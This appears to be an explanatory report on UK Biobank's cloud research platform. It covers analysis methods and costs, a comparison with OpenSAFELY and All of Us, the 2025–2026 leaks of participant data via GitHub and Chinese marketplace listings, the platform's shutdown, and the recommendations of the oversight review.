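Letting the projects finish was fair to researchers who had planned years of work around their own copies of the data, and it meant that they didn't all have to move to the platform at once. It also delayed the full benefit of the new policy for participants by almost three years.

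### A successor platform

The contract with DNAnexus was due to end in June 2026. In December 2025, UK Biobank (2025) announced that it would hold a series of competitions leading to a new platform in 2028. DNAnexus would run the existing platform until then, under an extension of up to two years, and AWS would continue to host the data.

The first competition was for the system to check outgoing files. UK Biobank planned to invite bids for the cloud infrastructure (the storage and machines the platform runs on) in the second half of 2026. The competition for the platform would follow in the second half of 2027, because bidders needed to know which cloud it would run on.

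That schedule is tight because, if the extension runs out in mid-2028, the winner will have at most a year from the start of the competition to sign a contract, build the platform and move the users across. The first platform took about that long to get from its initial release for the drug companies to its public launch, and it had no existing users to move. If another company replaces AWS, someone will also have to transfer about 30 petabytes of data. AWS donated about £8 million worth of storage in the 2024 financial year, and a competitor might not match that.

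UK Biobank prioritised output checking partly because it could not gain official certification or obtain the family doctors' records without it. Under the timetable in the Oversight Committee's report, the automated checker would be complete between April and June 2027, nearly three years after DNAnexus finished marking the supplied files.

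## What researchers gained and lost by working on the platforms

Researchers cannot combine participants' records from UK Biobank and All of Us in one table, because neither biobank lets participant-level data leave its platform. This is a loss for geneticists, because larger samples make small effects easier to detect.

*Demonstrating paths for unlocking the value of cloud genomics* (Deflaux, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of studying the cohorts together, at a time when UK Biobank still let researchers download some data. The team included staff from both biobanks and from Verily, so it knew the platforms unusually well, and an ordinary research group would probably have found the work harder.

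### Two routes to the same question

The team ran a genome-wide association study of blood lipids, such as LDL cholesterol. Geneticists already know many of the variants that affect lipids, so the team could check its results against earlier work. The team had lipid measurements and DNA sequences for 37,754 All of Us participants and 190,982 UK Biobank participants.

In the first route, the researchers analysed each cohort on its own platform, then downloaded the summary statistics and combined them in a meta-analysis. In the second, they copied the UK Biobank data into the All of Us Workbench, merged the two sets of records and ran a pooled analysis.

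The team could pool the data only because UK Biobank had earlier allowed researchers to analyse some sequence data off its platform. It did not allow this for whole genomes, so the team used exomes from an early release of about 200,000 people, the last sequence data that could leave the platform.

| | Separate analyses, then combined | Pooled analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records were | Each cohort stayed on its own platform | UK Biobank records moved to the All of Us Workbench |
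| Variants linked to LDL cholesterol | 490 | 464 |
| Largest computing cost | $220, to extract All of Us data | $360, to merge the genetic data |
| Inputs and outputs of computing steps | 32 | 19 |
| Staff time | About twice as much | About half as much |

Analyzing the data separately saved $140 on the largest computing expense, but a few extra hours of a researcher's paid time would cancel that out. The team had to maintain two copies of its code and prepare the lipid measurements twice. It calculated that each added platform would add about four times as many steps as it would in a pooled analysis.

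### Combining two estimates

The usual method for the first route is inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to the more precise estimate. Each cohort's weight is

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example runs her blood pressure regression on both platforms. These figures are invented. In UK Biobank, each copy of the variant raises blood pressure by 0.50 units, with a standard error of 0.10, so the weight is 100. In All of Us, the effect is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.20, so the weight is 25. She then calculates

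combined effect = (100 × 0.50 + 25 × 0.80) ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.56

combined standard error = 1 ÷ √(100 + 25) = 0.089

A genome-wide study usually counts a variant as significant if its effect is at least about 5.45 times its standard error. The variant's ratio is 5.0 in UK Biobank and 4.0 in All of Us, so it falls short in each cohort alone. Combining the two results gives a ratio of 6.3, which is well above the threshold. The researcher needed only the effect and standard error from each cohort to do this, so she didn't have to move anyone's record.

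The method assumes that the variant has the same true effect in both cohorts. If it doesn't, 0.56 may not describe the effect in either one. She can check whether the two estimates are compatible. In this case they are, since their difference of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.22 and could easily be due to chance. *Meta-analysis of Cannabis Use Identifies Shared Genetic Loci with Sleep* describes a recent use of the same method on UK Biobank and All of Us.

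### What a pooled table adds

Pooling data helps most with rare variants. Deflaux and colleagues excluded any variant with fewer than six copies in the data under analysis, because their statistical method can't handle very small numbers. Suppose UK Biobank has four copies of a variant and All of Us has five. A researcher who analyzes the two datasets separately has to drop the variant from both, but can keep it after pooling them because the combined data has nine copies. About 1.5 million variants, most of them rare, appeared only in the pooled analysis.

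A pooled table also lets researchers compare the two sets of measurements directly. UK Biobank measured lipids systematically in a central laboratory, while the All of Us values came from health records. Deflaux and colleagues found that reconciling such differences was slower and more error-prone when they could not see the rows together. With only summary figures, researchers could not even chart the spread of cholesterol levels in the two cohorts, or match each patient in one cohort with a similar healthy person in the other.

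The two routes gave mostly the same results. In both analyses, 400 LDL variants reached significance, and both sets of results correlated strongly with earlier lipid studies. Another 90 variants reached significance only in the meta-analysis and 64 only in the pooled analysis. Some of these fell just short of the cutoff in the other analysis, and others had failed one of its filters. Statisticians had already shown that the two methods should give equivalent results on equivalent data, so the filtering and differences between the cohorts probably explain more of the disagreement than the choice of method does.

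About a fifth of the variants that only one of the two analyses found were most common in people of neither European nor Asian ancestry. Among rare variants most common in people of African or American ancestry, six appeared only in the pooled analysis and two only in the meta-analysis. These numbers are too small to show that pooling is generally better for these groups, and the study did not establish which of the extra findings were correct.

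A privacy rule had a larger effect than the choice of route. All of Us restricts the publication of figures about small groups. Since one person can carry two copies of a variant, the team would normally have had to remove every variant with fewer than 40 copies. An earlier version of the manuscript, *Cloud gazing*, followed this rule and kept only 30% of the variants from All of Us and 23% of those from UK Biobank for the meta-analysis. For the published version, the team obtained a rare exception from the Resource Access Board. Researchers without an exception would lose the rarest variants, which make up most of the total.

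Deflaux and colleagues suggested that biobanks could let measurements such as cholesterol levels move between platforms while the genomes stayed where they were, or place copies of several datasets on one platform that all the custodians trusted. In 2024, UK Biobank instead required new projects to keep the measurements on the UKB-RAP along with the genomes.

### Sending the code to each site

In a federated analysis, the researcher sends the same code to every site that holds data. Each site runs it on its own records and returns totals or other summaries, which the researcher combines. A meta-analysis is a simple version in which each site returns one set of results.

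For some calculations, a federated analysis gives exactly the same answer as pooling the data. The blood pressure table has ten columns. Each biobank could return 66 numbers: the number of participants (1), the sum of each column (10), the sum of each column's squares (10), and the sum of the products of each pair of columns (45). The researcher adds the two sets and calculates the same coefficients and standard errors she would get from a merged table. Other models need several rounds. In a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as a diagnosis, the biobanks return totals, the researcher updates the coefficients, and the biobanks run the code again until the coefficients stop changing meaningfully.

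Totals could also make it possible to study the variant with four copies in one cohort and five in the other. But a site would have to release figures about at most four or five people, which a rule on small counts is meant to prevent. The researcher still can't inspect the rows, so if one site records blood pressure in different units, the code may run without errors and give a wrong answer.

Every site also has to be willing to run outside researchers' code, and all the sites have to be available at the same time. Deflaux and colleagues suggested standard interfaces for coordinating such analyses as one improvement platforms could make. Sng, Kaphle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing UK biobank cloud-based research analysis platform* that custodians need to design for federated access from the start.

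### Researchers who never see the records

OpenSAFELY was designed this way. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), who helped to build the platform, report in *OpenSAFELY* that it covers the family doctors' records of more than 99% of people in England. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the two companies that supply most of the doctors' software.

On the UKB-RAP, a researcher can open her table and scroll through it. On OpenSAFELY, she first describes the table she wants in a query language called ehrQL. The software generates made-up rows with the same columns, and she writes and tests her regression on this dummy data. When the code works, she submits it, and the platform runs it on the real records. She sees only the resulting tables and graphs, inside the secure environment.

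To take files out of OpenSAFELY, a researcher explains what each one contains and what she has done to protect patients. At least two trained people check each request and can approve a file, ask for changes or reject it. OpenSAFELY reports that its checkers have handled most requests in under seven days. The platform logs every run on a public website, and researchers must publish their code within 12 months of first running it on patient data. Patients can therefore see what a researcher did with the records as well as what she promised to do.

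OpenSAFELY says this design has won over people who objected to earlier national schemes for family doctors' records. They include medConfidential, the group that has criticised UK Biobank's platform.

Dummy data can show that the code runs, but they won't contain the typing errors in real patients' records, such as a blood pressure of 1,200. Researchers often find such errors by looking at the rows of data. On OpenSAFELY they can't, so they have to write checks for the problems they can foresee and look for signs of the others in their results.

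The rule against seeing individual records applies only to researchers. Some developers and lead investigators at the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group that builds OpenSAFELY, can open tables of these records to develop its tools, according to the data statement in *Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study*. The tables do not contain names, but OpenSAFELY treats such data as potentially identifiable.

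Nab and colleagues explain that one ehrQL query works at both companies, even though their databases are arranged differently. This makes OpenSAFELY a working federated system with two sites, but research access to the second site, Optum, was temporarily closed in January 2026 while Optum and NHS England tried to agree on funding.

For most of its existence, OpenSAFELY also allowed only research on COVID-19. In February 2026, the Bennett Institute announced that researchers could apply to study other subjects for £25,000 per project (*OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). Family doctors' practices had to agree to the wider use, and over 80% had done so by January, according to the minutes of OpenSAFELY's oversight board (OpenSAFELY, 2026). According to the same minutes, OpenSAFELY's service contract with NHS England was due to expire in November 2026 and a renewal was under way.

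It is unclear whether UK Biobank could copy OpenSAFELY's arrangement. When NHS England announced plans to expand OpenSAFELY in 2023, the platform had supported over 150 projects at 22 organisations, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. UK Biobank had thousands of projects under way, and many of its researchers work with genomes and scans, which are much harder to imitate with dummy data than a table of blood pressures.

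### What an analysis costs

Many objections to the UKB-RAP were about money, and researchers have measured the cost of a standard genome-wide study on it. In *A scalable variational inference approach for increased mixed-model association power*, Loya, Kalantzis and colleagues (2025) ran several programs on the platform to test 13.3 million variants in 405,088 people, analysing 50 traits at once. Traits can be quantitative, such as height, or binary, such as whether someone has a disease.

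| Program | Bill for 50 quantitative traits | Bill for 50 binary traits |
|---|---|---|
| REGENIE | £24.20 | £506.90 |
| FastGWA | £37.30 | £98.10 |
| Quickdraws | £93.00 | £395.90 |
| SAIGE | Not listed | £2,834.90 |
| BOLT-LMM | £7,500 (estimated) | Not listed |

Analysing a quantitative trait with REGENIE cost about 50 pence. The choice of program could multiply the bill by about 300, so a researcher who moved an old method to the cloud unchanged might pay far more than expected. However, the cheapest program does not always find the most associations. On the quantitative traits, Quickdraws found about 5% more than REGENIE and 23% more than FastGWA. Loya and colleagues developed Quickdraws, so they had an interest in the comparison, but they also reported that REGENIE was cheaper for these traits.

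These bills are also close to the lowest possible, because Loya and colleagues tried up to four types of machine and reported the cheapest for each program. A less experienced group would also pay for failed runs and badly chosen machines.

Analysing whole genomes costs far more. Sng and colleagues, based in Australia, looked for variants linked to coronary artery disease in about 51,000 UK Biobank participants. They analysed two chromosomes and estimated that the whole genome would take 4,300 hours of computing and cost £4,200. Much of the cost came from checking the quality of the data. On chromosome 9, the first round of checks cost £176.50, while the part of the REGENIE analysis that they ran on the platform cost £2.75.

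They also showed how much skill matters. By processing many files at once, they cut the average time for the first check from 30 minutes per file to under two minutes. Switching to a smaller machine then cut the cost per file by 44% with almost no loss of speed. Researchers can save more by using spare machines at a discount. In DNAnexus' *UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform Rate Card* (2021), a machine with 36 processors cost 89 pence an hour at the full rate and 24 pence discounted. But the cloud company can take back a discounted machine mid-job, and the researcher may lose unsaved work.

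These measurements make some of the 2024 complaints look exaggerated for routine genetics, but they don't refute them. Timothy Raben, a statistical geneticist at Michigan State University, wrote in a thread on X, reported by The Transmitter, that running all his analyses on the platform would double his annual research expenses. Researchers who develop new methods, like the imaging groups, may rerun an analysis many times. On UK Biobank's forum, in *Any new information compute credits*, a user called Michel complained that the people who controlled the team's budget were unhappy about unplanned costs.

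In its reply to Michel, UK Biobank pointed to its computing credits and download exemptions. A £1,000 credit would pay for about 40 runs of the cheapest batch of 50 quantitative traits, but less than a quarter of the whole-genome analysis. Imaging researchers, who later gained a route to exemptions, claimed that their costs would rise up to tenfold. None of the bills here covers brain scans, so they can't be used to check that claim.

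### Missing tools and reliance on one company

Sng and colleagues also found that PolyFun, a program for narrowing down which variant in a region causes a disease, was not available on the UKB-RAP, so they ran that step on their own computers. To save money, they ran the first stage of REGENIE locally too, using genotype data they had downloaded earlier. A new project could not do that, because UK Biobank no longer offers that download.

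Another problem was that the software connecting the platform's machines to its stored files limited how many files a machine could read at once, and the genomes come in 145,207 files. Researchers also face technical chores outside the UKB-RAP. Schönherr, Schachtl-Riess and colleagues (2024) say in *Performing highly parallelized and reproducible GWAS analysis on biobank-scale data* that researchers running genome-wide studies often spend a substantial part of their time on such chores instead of on the biology. They built a pipeline that automates many of the steps, and ran it both on their university's computers and on Amazon's ordinary cloud.

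UK Biobank answers complaints about missing tools by saying that researchers can add their own. This is partly right, since Sng and colleagues wrote a program, RAPpoet, to manage their files and used it successfully on the platform. But they specialize in large-scale computing, and a small medical research group might not have anyone who could do the same.

RAPpoet also shows how researchers come to depend on a supplier. It needs DNAnexus's own command software, so it won't run on another company's platform without changes. If UK Biobank chooses a different supplier for its planned 2028 platform, many groups will have to rewrite similar code. Deflaux and colleagues recommended that platforms let researchers use the cloud's standard tools, which would make switching easier.

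The charge for downloading results is minor by comparison. At DNAnexus's 2021 price of about 4 pence per gigabyte, fifty sets of genome-wide results of 500 megabytes each would cost about £1 to download.

Researchers who get stuck can ask DNAnexus for help, but only some of it is free. A little over two years after the launch, the company introduced paid service packages alongside its standard support (*Announcing Additional Support for the UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform*). Researchers depend even more on the platform staying open. UK Biobank acknowledged that the platform's closure in April 2026 had "serious consequences for researchers" (*Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*).

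### Repeating someone else's analysis

A platform should make published research easier to check, because everyone can work on the same data with the same software, but in practice it can also make checking harder. Nab and colleagues point out that when researchers write code inside a secure environment, someone has to check the code for patient information before it can leave. For a large project with many scripts, this may take so much work that researchers never share all of them.

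OpenSAFELY avoids the problem because researchers write their code outside the secure environment, using dummy data. UK Biobank and All of Us researchers usually write theirs in the environment that holds the real records.

Even published code often fails to run. Nab and colleagues cite a study of files in R, a statistical language, that researchers had deposited in a public archive. When others ran the files, 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after some tidying up. OpenSAFELY therefore runs every analysis in a Docker container, a package that includes the exact software versions the code needs. Deflaux and colleagues list support for such containers as a useful feature of existing platforms.

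Reproducing a result also requires the same data. TPP rebuilds OpenSAFELY's database every week, and between rebuilds patients may enter or leave it by changing practice, and doctors may correct old entries. A researcher who runs the same code a month later may therefore get slightly different numbers. All of Us has fixed, numbered versions, which make results easier to check, but it dropped the oldest ones when it changed platforms in 2026. A university that had downloaded one of those versions could have kept it until its contract ended.

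### Researchers in poorer countries

UK Biobank and its partners promoted the platform as a way to open the data to scientists without powerful computers. DNAnexus' *Celebrating a Birthday*, published a year after the launch, claimed that approved researchers now needed only a laptop and an internet connection. It also said they could select a group of participants in 20 minutes instead of three months, but did not explain how the company had measured either figure.

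The platforms can open the data to more researchers, who don't have to download and store it themselves. The genome files that Sng and colleagues worked from take up 1,510 terabytes, which would take about 140 days to download at one gigabit per second. Few universities in poorer countries could receive and store them.

The evidence that such researchers have benefited is much weaker. DNAnexus counted over 2,500 users in 2022, of whom 41% were in the United States, 23% in the UK, 12% in the Asia-Pacific region and 24% elsewhere. These categories don't separate rich countries from poor ones, because Asia-Pacific includes Japan and Australia, and "elsewhere" includes most of Europe. The company also gave no figures for researchers who downloaded data before the platform opened, so readers can't tell from its figures whether access became more equal.

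Researchers who have a laptop still need to pay for the computing, and some can't. UK Biobank recognises this and offers credits, as well as reduced access fees for students, early-career researchers and those in lower-income countries. According to DNAnexus, up to $500,000 in credits was available from Amazon for early-career researchers and those in poorer countries. That would pay for roughly 90 whole-genome analyses at the price Sng and colleagues estimated, assuming about $1.30 to the pound.

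## 2024 to 2026: data leave UK Biobank and the platform closes

UK Biobank ended routine downloads in 2024, partly to stop copies of participants' data from spreading. Over the next two years, researchers who had downloaded data before the change accidentally published some of it with their code. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered tables apparently exported from the new platform.

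### Participants' records in public code

Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind a paper so that others can check it. Many post it on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. A project folder might hold both the program that runs the blood pressure regression and the table of participant data it reads. If the researcher uploads the whole folder, the table becomes public too.

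UK Biobank first found participant data in a public code repository in 2022, according to a March 2026 message to participants from its chief executive, Rory Collins (UK Biobank). It had the researcher remove the data and reminded everyone else that the contract forbade sharing. But it kept finding new cases as journals encouraged more researchers to publish their code, and it found them more often during 2025.

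The Guardian published an investigation of these exposures on 14 March 2026. Arab48's Arabic-language account of the investigation, *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026), describes one exposed dataset with millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal notices asking it to remove files. Hundreds of repositories were removed, but experts said some data remained online.

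Deleting a file from GitHub does not delete the copies other people have already made. Software Heritage, an archive of public code, routinely copies repositories from other sites. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee lists it among the places where participant data have turned up, along with Zenodo, a repository for research files, and Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site.

### How the journalists found a volunteer's record

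The exposed files contained no names or addresses. To test how well this protected participants, the journalists used one participant's month and year of birth and some details of an operation, all of which she had given them. With these they found her diagnoses in one of the published datasets.

A rough calculation shows why so little information can be enough to identify someone. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so their birthdays fall in about 360 months. A file of 400,000 participants would average about 1,100 people per birth month. If one in a thousand of them had a particular operation in a particular year, only about one person would match. UK Biobank withholds the exact date of birth, but the month and year are enough for this search.

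Collins replied that the test was not a failure of confidentiality, because the participant had given the journalists the information herself. He also pointed out that she intended to stay in the study. He told participants that UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone being identified against their will in 14 years of sharing data, and advised them to be careful about what they revealed online.

He was right that she had cooperated, but her relatives or colleagues might well have known the same two facts without asking her. Someone who used those facts to find her record would also see every other diagnosis in it. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, since a person who looked up a neighbour would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. But one successful test does not show how often the method works, and a participant who had never had an unusual operation would be harder to find.

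UK Biobank had already taken several steps against accidental publication. It required researchers to complete training and check their code with a tool it had built, and it ran daily automated searches of code repositories. According to its data security page, it also suspended a major US university because one of the university's researchers had been careless with the data.

The Oversight Committee expects the problem to end once researchers work only on the UKB-RAP, because they will have no local table to upload with their code. That should prevent most accidents, though someone would still have to check that notebooks leaving the platform contain no saved rows of data.

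### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, a person-to-person marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Oversight Committee reconstructed what followed in its June 2026 report.

Over the next three days, UK Biobank staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download free from a journal's website. Some also mentioned All of Us and two other biobanks, FinnGen in Finland and China Kadoorie Biobank. UK Biobank then warned those biobanks. Three listings appeared to offer UK Biobank's participant-level data.

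UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer to get more information about the first listing. For another listing, UK Biobank asked a company that already monitored the internet for it to obtain a sample of the data. Staff could then compare the sample with UK Biobank's records and work out which approved project it had come from.

| Project UK Biobank identified | What the seller showed or supplied | The institution's explanation |
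|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Screenshots from a table said to cover all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login and exported the data |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital | An offer of code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot showing participants' ID numbers | None so far for the screenshot |
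| Tongji Hospital | A sample table with a limited set of health outcomes | A temporary employee outside the project used a registered researcher's account and exported the data |

The Beijing case is the least clear. The lead researcher contacted the seller, obtained details of the dataset on offer and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the Beijing project had received. UK Biobank asked for a copy and agreed. It had supplied that dataset to another project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the ID numbers in the seller's screenshot belonged to the Beijing project, and nobody has explained how the seller got them. UK Biobank banned both hospitals on that project but may reconsider when the investigation ends.

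A further tip arrived on 25 April, after the story became public. It alleged that MUMDATA, a Chinese company that sells training in medical data analysis, was using participant-level data without permission. UK Biobank could not conclusively link the sample it received to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University. It demanded that the university have the screenshot removed.

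### How much UK Biobank could confirm

The committee believes that in all three Xianyu cases, people altered tables on the UKB-RAP and then exported them. For Second Xiangya and Tongji, that belief relies heavily on what the lead researchers told UK Biobank, which had little opportunity to check their accounts. A lead researcher whose institution faces a ban has a reason to blame someone outside the project. For the Beijing listing, the report identifies no individual and does not describe an export.

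The Second Xiangya project also held data it had downloaded before the 2024 change, so a table for sale could have come from that older copy. Matching ID numbers to a project would not show which copy the seller had used. The platform's logs might show which, and UK Biobank had begun to review archived logs going back to mid-2024, but the committee warned that they might be incomplete.

It is also unclear who the sellers were working for, if anyone, and who stood to gain. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, opened a separate inquiry into whether a third party had committed a criminal offence.

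UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data from the three listings. Ian Murray, the minister who announced the incident to Parliament, gave the same assessment in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026), based on a conversation the government had with "the vendor", evidently Alibaba. That is useful evidence, because Alibaba runs the marketplace, Xianyu. But sellers deliver data outside Xianyu, and some of the listings mentioned an online storage service, also run by Alibaba. A buyer who found a seller on Xianyu could have paid and received the files elsewhere.

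UK Biobank's monitoring company also acquired five datasets linked to Xianyu listings. Four contained public summary statistics, and the fifth was the participant-level table traced to Tongji. Another dataset came from the Beijing researcher's dealings with the seller. At least some sellers could therefore deliver what they advertised, and the belief that there were no sales means only that UK Biobank knows of no other recipient.

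### Why the 2024 controls didn't stop the exports

According to the committee, the people behind the listings took tables that UK Biobank had blocked from download in 2024, changed them and exported them as if they were results. They didn't need to break into the platform or defeat the block.

UK Biobank vets every researcher it registers, but if the hospitals' statements are accurate, it had never vetted the postgraduate at Second Xiangya or the temporary employee at Tongji, who used accounts belonging to people who had passed its checks. In terms of the Five Safes, this would be a failure of safe people as well as safe outputs.

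An airlock would address the exports but not the borrowed logins. An unregistered person using one could still photograph a few rows on screen. Such small disclosures are realistic, since the Beijing and Soochow investigations both began with screenshots. The committee claims that the incident "should no longer be possible" once outputs are checked. That is reasonable for the export of a whole table, but not for every way of taking data out.

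DNAnexus's monitoring alerts came too late to stop a download, and the internet and dark web searches that UK Biobank paid for did not find the listings. An independent risk expert appointed by the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about the listings without the anonymous email.

### Why UK Biobank had no airlock

UK Biobank already knew about the gap. An outside consultancy began specifying an automated output checker in March 2025, and staff finished the specification in February 2026 with advice from Genomics England, All of Us and others. UK Biobank had just begun inviting bids when the listings appeared.

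The system has two parts. The first is a holding area where files wait for a decision. UK Biobank expected to complete it in October or November 2026. The second is a "decision engine", software that uses AI to check whether a file contains participant-level data and passes doubtful cases to a person. UK Biobank expected to connect the two between April and June 2027.

UK Biobank's reason for not checking files by hand in the meantime was that this would take at least 80 full-time staff. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, according to its data security page, so each checker would cover about 60 active researchers a month, or three per working day. That staffing level doesn't seem excessive, since one researcher may ask to take out many large files at once, but 80 salaries would be a heavy cost for a charity.

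Two other British platforms, Genomics England and Our Future Health, a newer study of volunteers' health, check outgoing files by hand, though on a smaller scale. According to Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, researchers can take out only findings that its staff judge effectively anonymous.

The estimate of 80 staff also assumes that UK Biobank would check, at its usual speed, everything researchers wanted to export. It could instead have limited how much each project exported, or made researchers wait longer. It now plans to reopen with a manual system of limited capacity. Researchers would have disliked either restriction in 2024, when many were already complaining about the platform. With hindsight, slower exports would have been much less disruptive than the shutdown that followed.

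medConfidential had criticised this gap before the listings came to light. It argued that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment (TRE) "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed whether the platform met the Five Safes. The criticism was fair, and the June report largely bears it out, because it confirms that nobody checked files before they left.

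### Copies outside the platform

An airlock has no effect on data that left before it existed. The Oversight Committee divided the institutions that may hold copies into several groups.

| Group | Approximate number | What UK Biobank expects |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions allowed to download before August 2024 | 1,500 | They delete the data when their projects end |
| Institutions whose contracts have ended but which have not confirmed deletion | 700 | They should already have deleted the data |
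| Institutions with exemptions granted after the 2024 change | 200 | They may keep the data until their exemption ends, usually at the end of 2026 |
| Institutions that exported participant-level data from the UKB-RAP against the rules | Unknown | They should never have had the copies |

The committee does not explain how much these groups overlap, so adding the numbers would be misleading. But even the 200 exemptions alone mean many copies, and UK Biobank can't count the institutions in the last row without examining years of platform logs.

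Either kind of disclosure can come from these copies. A researcher can upload an old table to GitHub by accident, and someone with access to the university's server can offer a copy for sale without logging in to the UKB-RAP. The committee wants UK Biobank to use its right to audit institutions, starting with the riskiest. Auditors can find files that researchers forgot to delete, but would have trouble finding any hidden on a personal drive.

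### Shutting down the platform

UK Biobank told the government about the listings on 20 April. The next day Alibaba removed new listings as they appeared, and it later set up automated searches to find more. Ministers asked UK Biobank to suspend access until it could stop participant data from leaving the platform again. DNAnexus began shutting down the platform at 10:45 am on 23 April so that it would be closed before Murray addressed Parliament.

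At 12:15, UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers that they had lost access. Any analysis running stopped immediately. A group that had paid for several days of computing could lose the unfinished work, though UK Biobank promised not to charge for interrupted jobs or for storage during the closure. The email said the platform should be available again in early May.

That proved far too optimistic. Researchers wrote to UK Biobank about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and grant milestones. By 7 May, it had received only 97 enquiries about the incident, compared with nearly 1,200 about ordinary matters. Many of the 28,582 may not have been using the platform at the time, and there was little point in complaining to a help desk that could not give a date. The committee found that researchers generally understood why the platform had closed but were losing patience.

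The closure most affected researchers who had moved all their work to the platform, as UK Biobank wanted in 2024, because they could no longer analyse the data. Researchers who still had a permitted copy on a university server could presumably carry on, although the committee regarded such copies as a risk that UK Biobank should remove.

UK Biobank also stopped accepting new applications, according to its application website. It paused work on adding data and postponed the next release to the first half of 2027 (UK Biobank, *When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

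### How participants found out

UK Biobank's board did not learn of the listings until 21 April, a week after the email. Participants heard two days later, mostly from the news. UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to publish anything before Murray spoke, and could then reach only some participants quickly. It sent about 313,000 emails over four days and about 112,000 letters, the last on 7 May. It spread out the emails because email providers might have treated a single mass mailing as spam.

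The committee found that this delay caused more dissatisfaction than anything else. People who heard about the incident from the media before UK Biobank contacted them lost trust, and the tone of their messages improved after they received its explanation.

By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed their withdrawal. The confirmed withdrawals were about one in 2,700 of the participants UK Biobank could contact. Most chose full withdrawal. For comparison, 166 people had withdrawn after earlier press reports about Chinese researchers using the data. The low number suggests most participants still supported the study, or at least did not object strongly enough to leave.

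### The nine recommendations

The committee published its report on 4 June, and UK Biobank's board accepted all nine recommendations:

1. Report serious incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. Obtain contact details for all participants and arrange to write to everyone on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of UK Biobank's systems.
4. Review how UK Biobank approves and monitors researchers, and consider tougher sanctions.
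5. Set up a dedicated security team to look for misuse and exposed data.
6. Get institutions to delete downloaded copies, and audit whether they have.
7. Prevent downloads of participant-level data with a manual airlock, followed by an automated one.
8. Commission research with other biobanks on how easily someone could re-identify participants, including with newer AI models.
9. Have the board reconsider how much risk it will accept.

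The recommendations on downloaded copies and the airlock address the two ways data got out. The committee did not propose a specific remedy for account sharing, and its recommendation on approving researchers comes closest to addressing that problem. The committee also asked that the automated airlock control what researchers bring onto the platform, which would make it harder to import another dataset that could help identify people.

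UK Biobank will need the research on re-identification to judge how serious the exposures were. The committee thought a participant was unlikely to be identified, but it had little basis for a precise estimate because, as it complained, work on the subject showed a "lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". It is also concerned that an AI model trained on the records could reproduce them.

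The review was not fully independent. Three of the five committee members were trustees, and the other two sat on UK Biobank's Information Governance Committee. The review's secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who had helped manage the response and was one of the executives interviewed. The reviewers nevertheless criticised the executives for telling the board and participants too slowly, and disclosed the gaps in their evidence. They had the access to staff and internal records that an outside review would have needed, but readers have to trust their account of this material.

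### Reactions and new government guidance

In the Commons debate on 23 April, an opposition MP asked whether the ban on the Chinese institutions was permanent, how UK Biobank knew that no other copies existed, and whether the Chinese state might have the full dataset (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026). The June report partly answers the first question. It can't answer the other two because UK Biobank has no way to find out who holds copies it doesn't know about.

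An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies scientists' comments to journalists, thought the recommendations were strong enough. The expert considered the move to the platform, with no participant-level downloads, the most important change because it replaced an arrangement "built on trust". But researchers were already using the platform when the tables were exported from it. UK Biobank still trusted them to export only results, and the airlock would change this.

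On 2 July the government published its guidance for publicly funded holders of human genomic data, which covers how they should decide on applications for access, including those from abroad. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, called the guidance timely after the concerns about UK Biobank and said it expected major holders to use secure data environments and control international access. UK Biobank is a charity, but the publicly funded Medical Research Council is one of its main funders, so the guidance presumably applies to it.

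The US had gone further in restricting international access. NIH's April 2025 ban would have kept all the hospitals linked to the listings from using its controlled-access data. UK Biobank has welcomed Chinese researchers, and in 2019 it held a meeting in Beijing to encourage them to apply. After the listings, it banned particular hospitals rather than the whole country.

Banning a country would reduce some risks, but it would also exclude many researchers who had followed the rules, perhaps including the one who reported the listings. It would do nothing about accidental publication on GitHub. The only institution that UK Biobank says it suspended for that was American.

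### Plans for a phased reopening

The Oversight Committee had written that the platform would stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs, probably by hand at first. UK Biobank then found a way to reopen sooner. Collins (2026) told researchers in *UKB-RAP* that they could return in phases from September but could not download anything at first. They could run the blood pressure regression and read its thirty-one numbers on screen, but could not download the results file.

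A manual Output Checking System would follow later in the year and release a limited number of files. UK Biobank hoped to have the automated version by early 2027. Blocking all downloads at first is safer than reopening with the old download rules because it does not depend on anyone judging a file correctly, but it is much less useful to researchers who need to send a table to a journal or combine results with those from another biobank.

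UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for reopening. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform, including its new controls on uploads from untrusted sources, was secure. The public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied with its security. Each project and its institution had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of data from finished projects.

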